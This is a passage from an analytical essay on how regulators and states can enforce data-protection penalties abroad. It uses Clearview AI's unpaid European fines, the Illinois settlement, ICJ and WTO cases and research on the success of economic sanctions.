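In December 2025 the Upper Tribunal let Clearview take the case to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The hearing ran from October 19 to 21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, takes the three grounds from the written argument of Privacy International, which supports the ICO in the case:

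1. whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK
2. whether its processing is related to monitoring by its customers
3. whether that processing escapes the law because the customers are foreign states

Clearview has to win the first ground and at least one of the other two for its appeal to succeed. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

The first ground may get harder to argue as the product changes. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reports that in September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that starts from a face and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates. That is hard to describe as mere identification. The tool probably won't count in this appeal, because the first tribunal held that the ICO's power depends on the service as it was in 2022.

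Even a complete victory for the ICO would only send the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider whether Clearview broke the law. That hearing would take place more than four years after the fine. If the ICO won there too, American courts would still refuse to enforce the fine.

Clearview has spent money fighting the UK case, although it simply ignored the Greek regulator. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business, which would not be true of an order it could safely ignore. Clearview may be worried that courts elsewhere would follow a British ruling, since it is also in litigation in Canada, or it may hope to sell to British police one day. Either would mean that the UK has slightly more leverage than a *V* of zero suggests.

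### Penalising the customers

A regulator that can't reach a foreign seller can still penalise its domestic customers. In February 2021 Sweden's DPA fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview's service unlawfully. Newsio's *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (2023) puts the fine at more than 300,000 dollars. The DPA avoided the usual enforcement problems because the police are based in Sweden, have a budget and must obey Swedish law, which for police work follows a separate EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. It also ordered the police to train their staff and try to get Clearview to erase what officers had uploaded.

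When the Dutch DPA announced its fine against Clearview in September 2024, it also warned Dutch organisations that using the company's tool was illegal and could bring heavy penalties. The warning's effect is hard to judge because Clearview said it had no Dutch customers. But no European police force is publicly known to be a paying customer today, and European users seem able to open the tool only through a VPN.

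This indirect route requires the fewest resources and is the most convincing, but it protects Europeans only from European police. Clearview's most important customers are American agencies, and all sides in the British case agreed that the GDPR does not reach foreign states. It might reach private contractors to those states. The Upper Tribunal said Clearview had to prove that its contractor customers exercise a government's authority, and that it hadn't. But most of those contractors are presumably American too, so a DPA would again have to enforce against firms abroad.

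DPAs could also act against Clearview's suppliers. The British tribunal found that an outside company hosts Clearview's images in the cloud. If that company has a large European business, it has much more to lose than Clearview does. No DPA seems to have tried this, possibly because the DPA would have to show that hosting an American client's data in America was connected to the supplier's European offices.

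### Directors and prosecutors

Fining a company's directors could work where fining the company doesn't, because directors may want to travel, own a house or work in Europe. The Dutch DPA said in September 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. Dutch administrative law lets an authority penalise those who direct a company's violation, and the DPA's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, argued that directors are already liable if they know of the breach, could stop it and choose not to.

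The DPA confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that the inquiry existed but refused to release any documents, saying that even the file names would reveal too much. It has announced no fine against a director. If it did impose one, it would have the same trouble getting it paid, though on a smaller scale, since a New York court has no more reason to collect a Dutch penalty from a person than from a company.

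Criminal law goes further, since a state can arrest a person. On October 28, 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Article 84 of the GDPR requires member states to set other penalties for breaches, especially those that carry no administrative fine, and these penalties may be criminal. Austria created such a penalty in section 63 of its data-protection act, which makes it a crime to use, pass on or publish personal data obtained unlawfully or solely through one's job, with intent to enrich oneself unlawfully or to violate somebody's right to secrecy. The maximum penalty is one year in prison or a fine.

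Section 63's one-year maximum sentence is just too short for extradition from the United States, because the EU's agreement with the United States covers only offences punishable by more than one year in both countries. It is just long enough for a European arrest warrant, which works between EU countries and requires a maximum of at least 12 months. In principle, then, a Clearview executive would be safe from extradition in the United States but could be arrested while visiting France, although France could refuse to hand the person over if the conduct wasn't also a crime there. Prosecutors would also have to prove intent, and the defendant would point out that the photographs were public.

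A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and no charges seem to have followed so far. Prosecution still looks like the most promising route against the people behind Clearview because it doesn't need an American court. It would keep Clearview's managers from travelling to Europe, but it is doubtful that they would give up a company worth hundreds of millions of dollars to avoid that.

### What Clearview accepted in Illinois

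Clearview has changed its conduct for Illinois, which has fewer people than the Netherlands. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before collecting a person's face geometry, and lets individuals sue for 1,000 dollars per negligent violation and 5,000 per reckless or intentional one. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, sued Clearview under the act, and they settled in May 2022, the same month as the ICO's fine.

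Clearview accepted a permanent order against giving private parties access to its database, except as the Illinois act allows, and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. It also agreed not to sell to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. The British tribunal recorded that Clearview afterwards also blocked searches of photographs with Illinois location data and stopped making vectors from images whose data linked them to the state. It did the same for images on servers with Illinois internet addresses, and for websites with words like "Chicago" in their address.

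This undercuts Ton-That's argument about the French. A photograph doesn't show that somebody lives in Illinois either, but Clearview found a rough way to filter by place once it had to. It could also filter out images from pages ending in ".fr" or servers in Lyon. Few pictures carry location data, so the filter would miss most pictures of French people, but it would still catch a good number. Clearview also used to let British residents ask it to stop using their images, but it withdrew that option.

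Illinois was not an especially important market for Clearview, but its courts could reach the company. American states must enforce each other's judgments, so an Illinois judgment can be enforced against Clearview in New York. If a million Illinois residents were in the database, the minimum damages would be $1 billion, more than four times the company's estimated value. In the model, *V* is very small, *F* is large and *p* is high, so market leverage plays almost no part.

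American courts have not stopped Clearview, however. Eleven lawsuits merged into a single class action in Chicago, and the lawyers agreed to a settlement that gave everyone in the database a share in a 23% stake in the company, worth about 52 million dollars at the January 2024 estimate. The settlement did not require Clearview to change what it does. On July 13, 2026, a federal appeals court overturned the settlement's approval because nobody had negotiated for the people outside four favoured states, who were to get one share each while Illinois residents got ten. Hamilton (2026), writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, sent the case back but found nothing wrong in principle with a settlement that leaves the business unchanged. He noted that Clearview was unlikely to surrender its business model voluntarily and that a trial might have used up its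 assets.

The plaintiffs' lawsuits were part of the reason there was so little to win. Investors' money and government contracts "had dried up during the litigation", according to a memo quoted in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*. The lawsuits therefore hurt Clearview in a way that the European fines apparently never did. But even a court with full power over the company got opt-outs, filters and an end to private sales without stopping the scraping.

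Clearview has since extended its opt-outs to California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in a state, when a new biometric law required it. Hamilton noted that objectors to the settlement had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate. Clearview appears to obey the laws that can be enforced against it.

### Whether the unpaid fines keep Clearview out of Europe

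The best defence of the European fines is that they keep Clearview out of the market even though it has not paid them, and this argument has some merit. As soon as Clearview had money in Italy, the Italian state could take it. If Clearview sold 3 million euros' worth of searches a year there, the outstanding fine would take its first six and a half years of revenue. Its customers would be police forces, which are part of the state, so Italy could collect the fine by withholding payment. The fines may also deter a buyer. A defence company with factories in France would think hard before merging with a firm that owes the French treasury 25 million euros.

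The dates count against this defence. Clearview's British trial ended in March 2020, two months after *The New York Times* revealed the company to the public and nearly two years before any European authority fined it. It stopped serving Canada in July 2020, while Canadian regulators were still investigating and before they had ordered anything. Publicity and the prospect of trouble seem to have been enough to end both the trial and the Canadian service.

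Other laws would now keep Clearview out of the EU anyway. The Swedish fine showed police forces what using the service could cost them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping the internet indiscriminately, with penalties of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover. The fines against Clearview probably add something to these barriers, but nobody can measure how much.

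Keeping Clearview out of the market also does little to protect the people whose photographs it holds. Its database roughly tripled between October 2022, when France imposed its fine, and May 2025. American immigration officers can search Europeans' photographs as easily as before. The first British tribunal thought it more likely than not that Clearview's customers abroad were monitoring people in the UK.

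More market leverage might not have helped much. If Clearview had a thriving European business and a regulator ordered it to delete every European face, it would have to find those faces among 60 billion images or, if it couldn't, rebuild its database. Clearview would sooner give up Europe, as it gave up Canada. WhatsApp raised the same difficulty in Nigeria, that its product can't easily be split, but for Clearview complying may mean losing the whole company.

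The fines have not driven out similar services either. PimEyes, a rival believed to be registered in Belize, offers face searches to anyone for a small fee and denies that it handles biometric data. IrpiMedia's reporters found other services that often operate anonymously, take payment in cryptocurrency and run from offshore jurisdictions. Some of these have European customers, so a regulator could try to cut them off from that market, but it would first have to find out who owns them.

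## What international courts can compel

No international court hears data-protection cases against companies. Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025) explains. The Dutch data protection authority therefore can't sue Clearview there; the Netherlands would have to sue the United States.

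It would also need something to accuse the United States of, and the American government has no obligation to collect a Dutch fine.

The European Court of Human Rights hears privacy complaints, but only against its member states. The EU's courts hear companies' challenges to decisions by EU bodies, as when Meta contested the EDPB's ban, but a DPA can't sue a firm there to collect a fine.

Governments could write a treaty that creates the missing obligation and names a court to enforce it. Whether that would help a regulator depends on what happens when a state loses a case and doesn't want to obey.

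### Consent and the Security Council

The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) describes three ways to do so. A state can accept jurisdiction in advance for disputes with any other state that has done the same, as 74 states had by September 2025. It can join one of the hundreds of treaties that refer disputes about them to the court. Or two states can agree to submit a particular dispute.

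The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China has none in force. That leaves treaties as a basis for jurisdiction, but the main one on data protection, the Council of Europe's Convention 108, has no clause sending disputes to the court, and neither country has joined it.

Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind both parties and cannot be appealed. If the losing state does not comply, Article 94(2) of the UN Charter lets the winner go to the Security Council, which may order measures "if it deems necessary". The Council has never done so. Any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution, so the United States could block the Council from enforcing a judgment against it.

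### Nicaragua and Avena

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the contras, rebels fighting its left-wing government. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point and stopped taking part. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed compensation, with the amount to be fixed later. That October Nicaragua sought enforcement from the Security Council. Eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for compliance and three abstained, but the United States vetoed it.

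Nicaraguans voted their government out in 1990. The new government wanted American aid and good relations with the United States, and in 1991 it dropped the case without having received any compensation under the judgment.

*Avena* is the more instructive failure, because this time the American president tried to comply. A treaty on consular relations requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they can contact their consulate. In March 2004 the ICJ found that American authorities had failed to tell this to 51 Mexicans who were later sentenced to death. It required the United States to review their convictions and sentences.

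In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to carry out the judgment, but he also withdrew from the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue. Texas refused to review the case of José Medellín, one of the 51 Mexican nationals it covered, and in March 2008 the US Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas*. It held that the ICJ's judgment was an obligation between governments, which American judges couldn't enforce unless Congress passed a law, and that the president couldn't make such a law alone. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, which gives the Security Council a power to enforce ICJ judgments that had never helped a winning state. He reasoned that because the Charter's remedy for disobedience was political, its drafters hadn't meant the judgments to bind national courts directly.

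Texas executed Medellín that August. In 2004, Oklahoma's governor had commuted the death sentence of another of the Mexicans, Osbaldo Torres, partly because of the ICJ's ruling.

A regulator whose government somehow won a data-protection case against the United States would face the same obstacle. Even a cooperative president couldn't simply order a company in California to pay a Dutch fine.

### How often states obey

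These two cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Constanze Schulte's comprehensive 2004 study found that states had openly defied the court's judgments in only four cases: Corfu Channel, Fisheries Jurisdiction, the Tehran hostages and Nicaragua. Jones's *Why Comply?* (2012) found no outright defiance in any case since Nicaragua and called the remaining noncompliance slight, though that understates what happened to Medellín. Joan Donoghue, then a judge on the court, estimated in 2014 that states had complied with perhaps three-quarters of its judgments.

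Garay and colleagues report that Colter Paulson found full compliance with 80% of the court's decisions from 1946 to 1987 but only 60% from 1987 to 2004. These rates are consistent with Schulte's four cases, since a state can fall short of full compliance without defying the court. The court also decided few cases in those years, so a few judgments could account for the whole fall. Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, passes on a warning from the court's registrar that compliance is hard to determine, because governments' declarations may not match their conduct and some effects appear only years later.

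States obey the court's provisional measures much less often. These are binding orders that apply until the court decides the case. In 2023, Matei Alexianu estimated that states complied with around half of them and that the rate was falling. Garay and colleagues think this decline will continue as the court hears more cases about wars. Russia didn't stop its invasion of Ukraine when the court ordered it to in 2022, and Garay and colleagues judge that Myanmar and Israel also failed to comply with orders in genocide cases.

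### Why some losers obey

Much of the good record of compliance probably comes from the kind of dispute that states bring. Two governments that ask the court to draw a border often care more about settling the question than about where the line falls. A government taken to court against its will under an old treaty has not asked for a ruling. A suit over an unpaid data-protection fine would look more like the second situation.

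Garay and colleagues note that weaker states increasingly turn to the International Court of Justice and often have little leverage to make the loser comply. But some stronger states have obeyed rulings in favor of weaker ones. In 2002 the court awarded the Bakassi peninsula, which has oil off its coast, to Cameroon. Nigeria, with several times Cameroon's population, had troops there. It objected at first, but in 2006 it signed a UN-brokered agreement witnessed by Britain, France, Germany and the United States. It withdrew its soldiers that summer and handed over the last of the territory in 2008.

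The next case, which concerned data, is even harder to explain by leverage. In December 2013 Australian agents seized documents and electronic files from the Canberra office of a lawyer working for Timor-Leste, a poor neighbour of about a million people. Timor-Leste sued, and in March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the material sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia returned the material in 2015, and Timor-Leste dropped the suit. Australia had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, probably cared about its reputation, and had little to lose by returning the material.

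Albania and Iran, two of the states on Schulte's list, eventually paid something. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about 844,000 pounds for warships damaged by mines in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused for more than forty years, then agreed in 1992 to pay 2 million dollars, and Britain agreed to release Albanian gold held in London since the Second World War. Iran ignored the court's 1980 order to free the American hostages, but released them in January 1981 under a settlement that unfroze much of its money abroad. The settlement put 1 billion dollars of that money into an account to pay American claimants who won before a new arbitration tribunal. Those claimants have since received more than 2 billion dollars. In both disputes, the winning state or its ally held assets the losing state wanted back.

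### Antigua's case against the United States

The ICJ's cases are mostly about borders and wars. The nearest parallel to a data-protection dispute is a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments sue each other over trade rules. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, licensed online casinos and betting sites that served Americans. The United States prosecuted their operators. Antigua argued that the United States had promised, in the WTO's agreement on services, to open its market to foreign gambling.

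*Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, the US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, gives all but the last two of these dates.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Antigua requests consultations | March 21, 2003 |
| A panel rules for Antigua | November 10, 2004 |
| The Appellate Body upholds the main findings | April 7, 2005 |
| Deadline for the United States to comply | April 3, 2006 |
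| A second panel finds that it hasn't | March 30, 2007 |
| An arbitrator sets Antigua's annual loss at $21 million | December 21, 2007 |
| The WTO authorises retaliation | January 28, 2013 |
| The United States still refuses to pay | August 2026 |

The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, accepted that a country may ban online gambling to protect public morals. The American ban failed because the United States hadn't shown that it applied the ban evenly, since American law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. The United States could therefore have complied by closing that exception, without letting in any Antiguan casinos. Instead, it announced in 2007 that it would withdraw its promise on gambling altogether, and offered larger trading partners, including the EU, better access to other service markets as compensation.

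Antigua asked for the right to retaliate by 3.4 billion dollars a year, the United States proposed half a million, and the arbitrator allowed 21 million. A winning country normally retaliates by raising tariffs on the loser's goods, but Antigua buys much of what it needs from the United States, so tariffs would have hurt Antiguans and barely affected Americans. The arbitrator therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights up to the same value. Managing IP's *WTO agrees Antigua and Barbuda can ignore US IP rights* raised the possibility of an internationally approved pirate site selling American music, films and software.

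Antigua has never opened such a download site. It preferred to negotiate, and Jamaica Observer (2025) reported that it hadn't received any payment. In 2018 its ambassador put the losses at $315 million, or $21 million a year for fifteen years. At that rate the total would now be about $480 million. Trade observers told the newspaper that managing a suspension of intellectual property rights could be difficult and costly. Antigua would have to value every download, and buyers in other countries couldn't legally import the copies.

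In the dispute with Antigua over internet gaming, the US ambassador said in 2018 that WTO rules don't provide for monetary payments, and it's true that they don't require them. The WTO ruled that the United States had to change its law and, when it didn't, gave Antigua the right to retaliate. But Wilkinson (2026), in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*, shows that the dispute continues, and the US Trade Representative still lists it as "pending" 23 years after it began.

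In early 2025 a senior Antiguan official expected it to take almost another generation. He also called the United States his country's most important trading partner. In November 2026 Antigua's prime minister said that his government had planned to vote for a UN resolution on Cuba but changed its vote after the United States warned that it could affect visa talks (Jamaica Gleaner, *PM says Antigua changed Cuba embargo vote due to ongoing visa talks*, 2026). Given that concern about visas, the government is unlikely to start selling pirated films.

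The United States, meanwhile, did enforce its law against foreign gambling companies. A 2006 law forbade American banks and card companies from handling payments for unlawful online gambling. PartyGaming, which operated from Gibraltar, stopped taking American customers within days, and in 2009 it agreed to pay American prosecutors $105 million. American officials did what a data-protection authority would like to do to Clearview, using their power over the payment system and access to a market of 300 million people.

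### The WTO without an appeals court

Antigua would do worse today because the World Trade Organization no longer guarantees binding dispute settlement. The EU's diplomatic service, in *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), dates that loss to December 11, 2019, when the Appellate Body had too few judges left to hear appeals. New judges need every member's agreement, and the United States has blocked appointments since 2017, complaining among other things that the body treated its own rulings as precedents. By September 2026 the United States had blocked the selection process a hundred times, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

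A country that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States did this in February 2026 after losing a case about its clean-energy tax credits, and that on the same day it blocked a proposal from 130 countries to fill the vacancies. If the United States had been able to do this in 2005, Antigua wouldn't even have won the right to retaliate.

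Other WTO members have set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, with arbitrators hearing appeals. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, Britain, China and Japan belong to it, but it binds only those who join, and the United States hasn't. The WTO's reform talks in October ran on four tracks, and dispute settlement isn't among those listed in WTO (2026). Countries still bring cases. On November 24 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on additional American duties (WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026)). But if Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which no longer functions.

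### Arbitration awards

Private arbitrators have no police either, but courts can seize the property of a company that ignores their decisions. Firms that trade across borders often agree in their contracts to arbitrate disputes, and the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to enforce the resulting awards. A court may refuse on only a few grounds, for instance if the loser had no proper notice, if the arbitrators decided something the parties hadn't agreed to submit, or if enforcement would be contrary to the country's public policy. The winner can therefore take an award made in Paris to a court in New York, Singapore or São Paulo if the loser has assets there.

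Investors can enforce awards against governments in much the same way, often under a separate convention, though state immunity protects embassies and much other public property. In June 2026 a divided American appeals court upheld an award of more than 100 million dollars against Venezuela to a Barbadian oil-field investor, according to Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*. The investor still has to find Venezuelan assets it can seize. Other creditors have pursued Citgo, an American oil refiner that Venezuela's state oil company owns.

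A data-protection authority (DPA) can't easily use arbitration against a foreign firm, because arbitrators get their power from an agreement, and a firm that ignores the DPA won't sign one. The EU–US Data Privacy Framework lets individuals take a participating American company to binding arbitration, but the arbitrators can order only non-monetary remedies, such as correcting or deleting the person's data.

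A data protection authority (DPA) could ask for an arbitration clause in a settlement when a company promises to change its practices in order to return to a market. The company might accept, and the DPA would lose almost nothing by asking. However, an American court might not enforce the clause, since the United States applies the New York Convention only to commercial disputes and a judge could see the award as, in effect, a foreign penalty.

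### Payments by EU member states

The EU's Court of Justice can fine member states. If a state ignores one of its judgments, the European Commission can ask the court to impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. For some failures to pass national laws that the EU requires, the Commission can ask for these penalties when it first brings the case.

On February 25, 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Spain to pay a lump sum of 15 million euros, plus 89,000 euros for each further day of delay, because it hadn't passed a law to carry out the EU's directive on personal data in police work. The law had been due in May 2018. Spain passed it three months after the ruling.

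In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus 1 million a day, for disobeying an earlier judgment on asylum seekers. Hungary refused, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to the country. It had done the same to Poland, whose unpaid daily penalty over its treatment of judges had reached hundreds of millions of euros. Hungary still kept its asylum rules, so even reliable collection of fines doesn't guarantee compliance.

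The Commission can withhold EU budget money from a member state, and leaving the EU to escape a penalty would harm that state far more than the penalty itself. The ICJ and the WTO control no money owed to the losing state, and the United States can disregard both without giving up much. An international data-protection court would need similar leverage, such as a deposit from each member state or a duty on national courts to treat its judgments as their own. Its power would still apply only to states. An EU judgment, for example, could force Ireland to change how it enforces the GDPR, but it couldn't compel a company in New York to do anything.

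### American sanctions on the International Criminal Court

A government can also impose sanctions on a court's officials. The International Criminal Court (ICC), another court in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and depends on its member states to arrest them. The United States isn't a member. In November 2024 the ICC issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and in February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on ICC officials. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors. The sanctions freeze these officials' American property and forbid American people and companies to provide them with services.

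The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never cut off the court itself, but the ICC decided later in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the court, said companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his hotel booking in France.

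Guillou had broken no French or Dutch law, and no European court had ruled against him. The American government didn't need a court ruling, because the companies he used every day were American and had to obey it. By contrast, a data-protection authority that wanted to make Expedia act in France would have to open an inquiry and wait for the appeals. The sanctions made the judges' lives much harder, but the International Criminal Court hadn't withdrawn the warrant by the end of 2025.

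## What embargoes and sanctions achieve

The American sanctions on International Criminal Court officials target a few named people, but governments more often sanction whole countries. The broadest kind of sanction is the embargo, a ban on trade with another state or on trade in certain goods. The United States has kept one on Cuba since the early 1960s. A DPA can't impose an embargo, because governments set trade policy. But an embargo usually rests on the same idea as blocking an app, that the target will give way to get its business back. Researchers can test that idea on more than a thousand sanctions cases.

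### How an embargo differs from blocking a firm

An embargo falls on everyone who trades with the target country, including the embargoing country's own exporters, while a market-access penalty falls on one firm and its users. If the EU stopped buying American software because Clearview hadn't paid its fines for copying people's photographs, thousands of American firms that had no part in the copying would lose sales, and Europeans would lose the software. Clearview sells nothing in the EU, so it would lose no sales.

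The target of an embargo can often trade with somebody else. European countries largely stopped buying Russian crude oil after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that China and India were taking close to 75% of Russia's crude exports by early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. Sanctioned countries can also make things for themselves. The same review reports that sanctions on Iran raised output in some branches of Iranian farming by up to 30%. A company blocked in Brazil has fewer ways to make up the loss, because it was probably already selling wherever else it could.

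Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, estimate that the sanctions of 2022 and 2023 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, relative to its trade with other countries. The cost of trading between Russia and each of China, India and Turkey fell over the same period. The researchers infer from their estimates that this could even have left Russia better off overall, but they advise caution with wartime trade data.

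A block on a firm can end when the firm meets specific demands, as when X returned to Brazil after doing what the court required. The aim of the US embargo on Cuba, by contrast, kept changing. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) traces it from compensation for seized property, to bringing down Castro's government, to stopping Cuba's military ventures in Africa, and in the 1990s to democracy. A government has little reason to concede if it expects another demand to follow.

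Full trade bans have become rare. They covered about 3% of country pairs in the early 1990s and have covered less than 0.1% since 2003. Felbermayr and colleagues think governments are reluctant to cause that much collateral damage. About 80% of the sanctions regimes in force in 2023 did not restrict trade and relied on measures such as travel bans and frozen bank accounts.

### How often sanctions work

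The best-known estimate, by Hufbauer and colleagues, is that sanctions at least partly succeed about a third of the time. They studied 174 episodes between 1914 and 2000, which yield 204 observations because some episodes had several goals or phases. They gave each observation two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An observation counts as a success if

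result × contribution ≥ 9

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success, so a case needs at least a 3 on both. A case in which the country got everything it wanted but owed little of it to sanctions therefore counts as a failure. Seventy of the 204 observations, or 34%, were successes. Sanctions with modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, succeeded in 22 of 43 cases (51%), while attempts to change a regime succeeded 31% of the time.

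The marks are judgments, based largely on what earlier scholars had concluded about each case. A 9 means only that sanctions helped a country towards a goal that it partly reached. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, calls these "tolerant standards".

An earlier edition of the book counted 40 successes in 115 cases up to 1990. The political scientist Robert Pape had already disputed that count in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), where he accepted five of the 40 successes, a little over 4% of all the cases. He credited sanctions only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sanctions or the threat of them came before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible.

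Pape attributed 18 of the 40 supposed sanctions successes to military force. India's supposed success against the princely state of Hyderabad in 1948, for instance, came after Indian troops had conquered it in four days. In another eight cases he found no real concession. Taiwan, for example, promised in 1976 to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but continued. He classed six more as trade disputes and three as impossible to decide.

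Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The League of Nations never imposed sanctions on Greece in 1925, because its council had rejected them in favour of a naval threat. But Pape rechecked only the 40 successes, so his recount could only lower the success rate. Hufbauer and colleagues also ask whether sanctions contributed to a result, whereas Pape asks whether they can produce one without force. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended the book, and Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

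A privacy regulator cannot use military force, so Pape's question of whether sanctions work without it is closer to the regulator's own. But Pape deliberately left out trade disputes, which the regulator's cases most resemble. He points out that a government in a trade dispute picks whichever option makes it richer, while a government facing political sanctions has to decide whether its political aims are worth the money. A firm deciding whether to add a consent screen is mostly working out which option is more profitable. Pape never denied that economic pressure can work in such cases, so his 4% figure is of little use for predicting how firms will respond.

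Yalcin and colleagues describe the Global Sanctions Database, the largest current collection of sanctions cases. It covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and records an outcome for each goal that governments stated. Of the 455 cases that cited human rights, around 40% ended in total or partial success, 15% failed, 5% ended in a settlement, and the rest were still running. Using an earlier version of the database, The New York Times (2022) reported that sanctions had at least partly achieved about half of all stated goals.

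This success rate is higher than Hufbauer's one third, and the sources may explain some of the difference. The database relies on public documents and on announcements by the governments that imposed the sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution with announcements that end sanctions after many years, because the policymakers' aims and constraints may have changed by then.

### Threats that work before any sanction

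The Global Sanctions Database doesn't record threats, so it misses every government that gave way before sanctions began. A government that would give in under sanctions does better to give in as soon as it believes the threat, so the governments that are actually sanctioned are mostly the stubborn ones. A study of them alone will underestimate what sanctions and the threat of them achieve.

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, collected 1,412 cases of threatened or imposed sanctions. Sanctions were imposed in 845 of them, and the other 567 ended at the threat stage. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, 576 cases succeeded, 262 of them at the threat stage. The success rate was 46% for cases that ended at a threat and 37% for those that went on to sanctions.

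Felbermayr and colleagues write that targets change their policies in over half of cases once threats are included. The newer data support this only on a loose definition:

| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 | Sanctions helped to reach at least part of the goal | 34% |
| Pape | 115 | Target conceded, and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
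| Morgan and colleagues, strict | 1,412 | Target gave way partly or wholly | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues, loose | 1,024 with known outcomes | Target gave way, or the two sides settled | 56% |

The threatening country usually gives something up in a settlement too, so 56% is best read as its chance of getting at least something.

The same bias probably affects views of data-protection law. Lists of fines and bans leave out Meta's pause in training AI on Europeans' posts, which Ireland's data-protection authority obtained through talks, and nobody knows how many products firms have quietly changed because of a regulator's letter.

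### Whether trade ties predict success

Hufbauer and colleagues use nearly the same rule as the earlier model of a firm's choices, that sanctions work when defying them harms the target more than complying. They also tested a measure close to market leverage, averaging for each case the sanctioning country's share of the target's imports and its share of the target's exports. The mean was 33% in the successes and 29% in the failures. With other factors held constant, heavier trade went with more success, but the link was seldom statistically significant.

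The cost that sanctions imposed was a better predictor of success, and so was a friendly relationship between the two countries. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between countries on cordial terms and 19% between adversaries. Allies have more trade and aid to lose, which is also a form of leverage, but Hufbauer and colleagues add that an ally worries less about looking weak in the next dispute.

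Countries that used sanctions to try to change another country's regime were on average far larger than their targets, and were more important trading partners to them than sanctioning countries were in any other type of case. Fewer than a third succeeded. A ruler who would lose power by complying won't give in because of a bad year for exports. Few regulators demand that much of a firm, though ordering Clearview to delete its database comes close.

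### BNP Paribas

Sanctions change the behaviour of companies more easily than that of governments, and secondary sanctions make use of this by penalising firms in third countries for dealing with the target. They usually deny those firms access to the sanctioning state's market or currency, so that a French or Japanese company has to choose between doing business with Iran and with the United States. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that American sanctions have cost Cuba considerably more by reducing its trade with third countries than by ending its trade with the United States.

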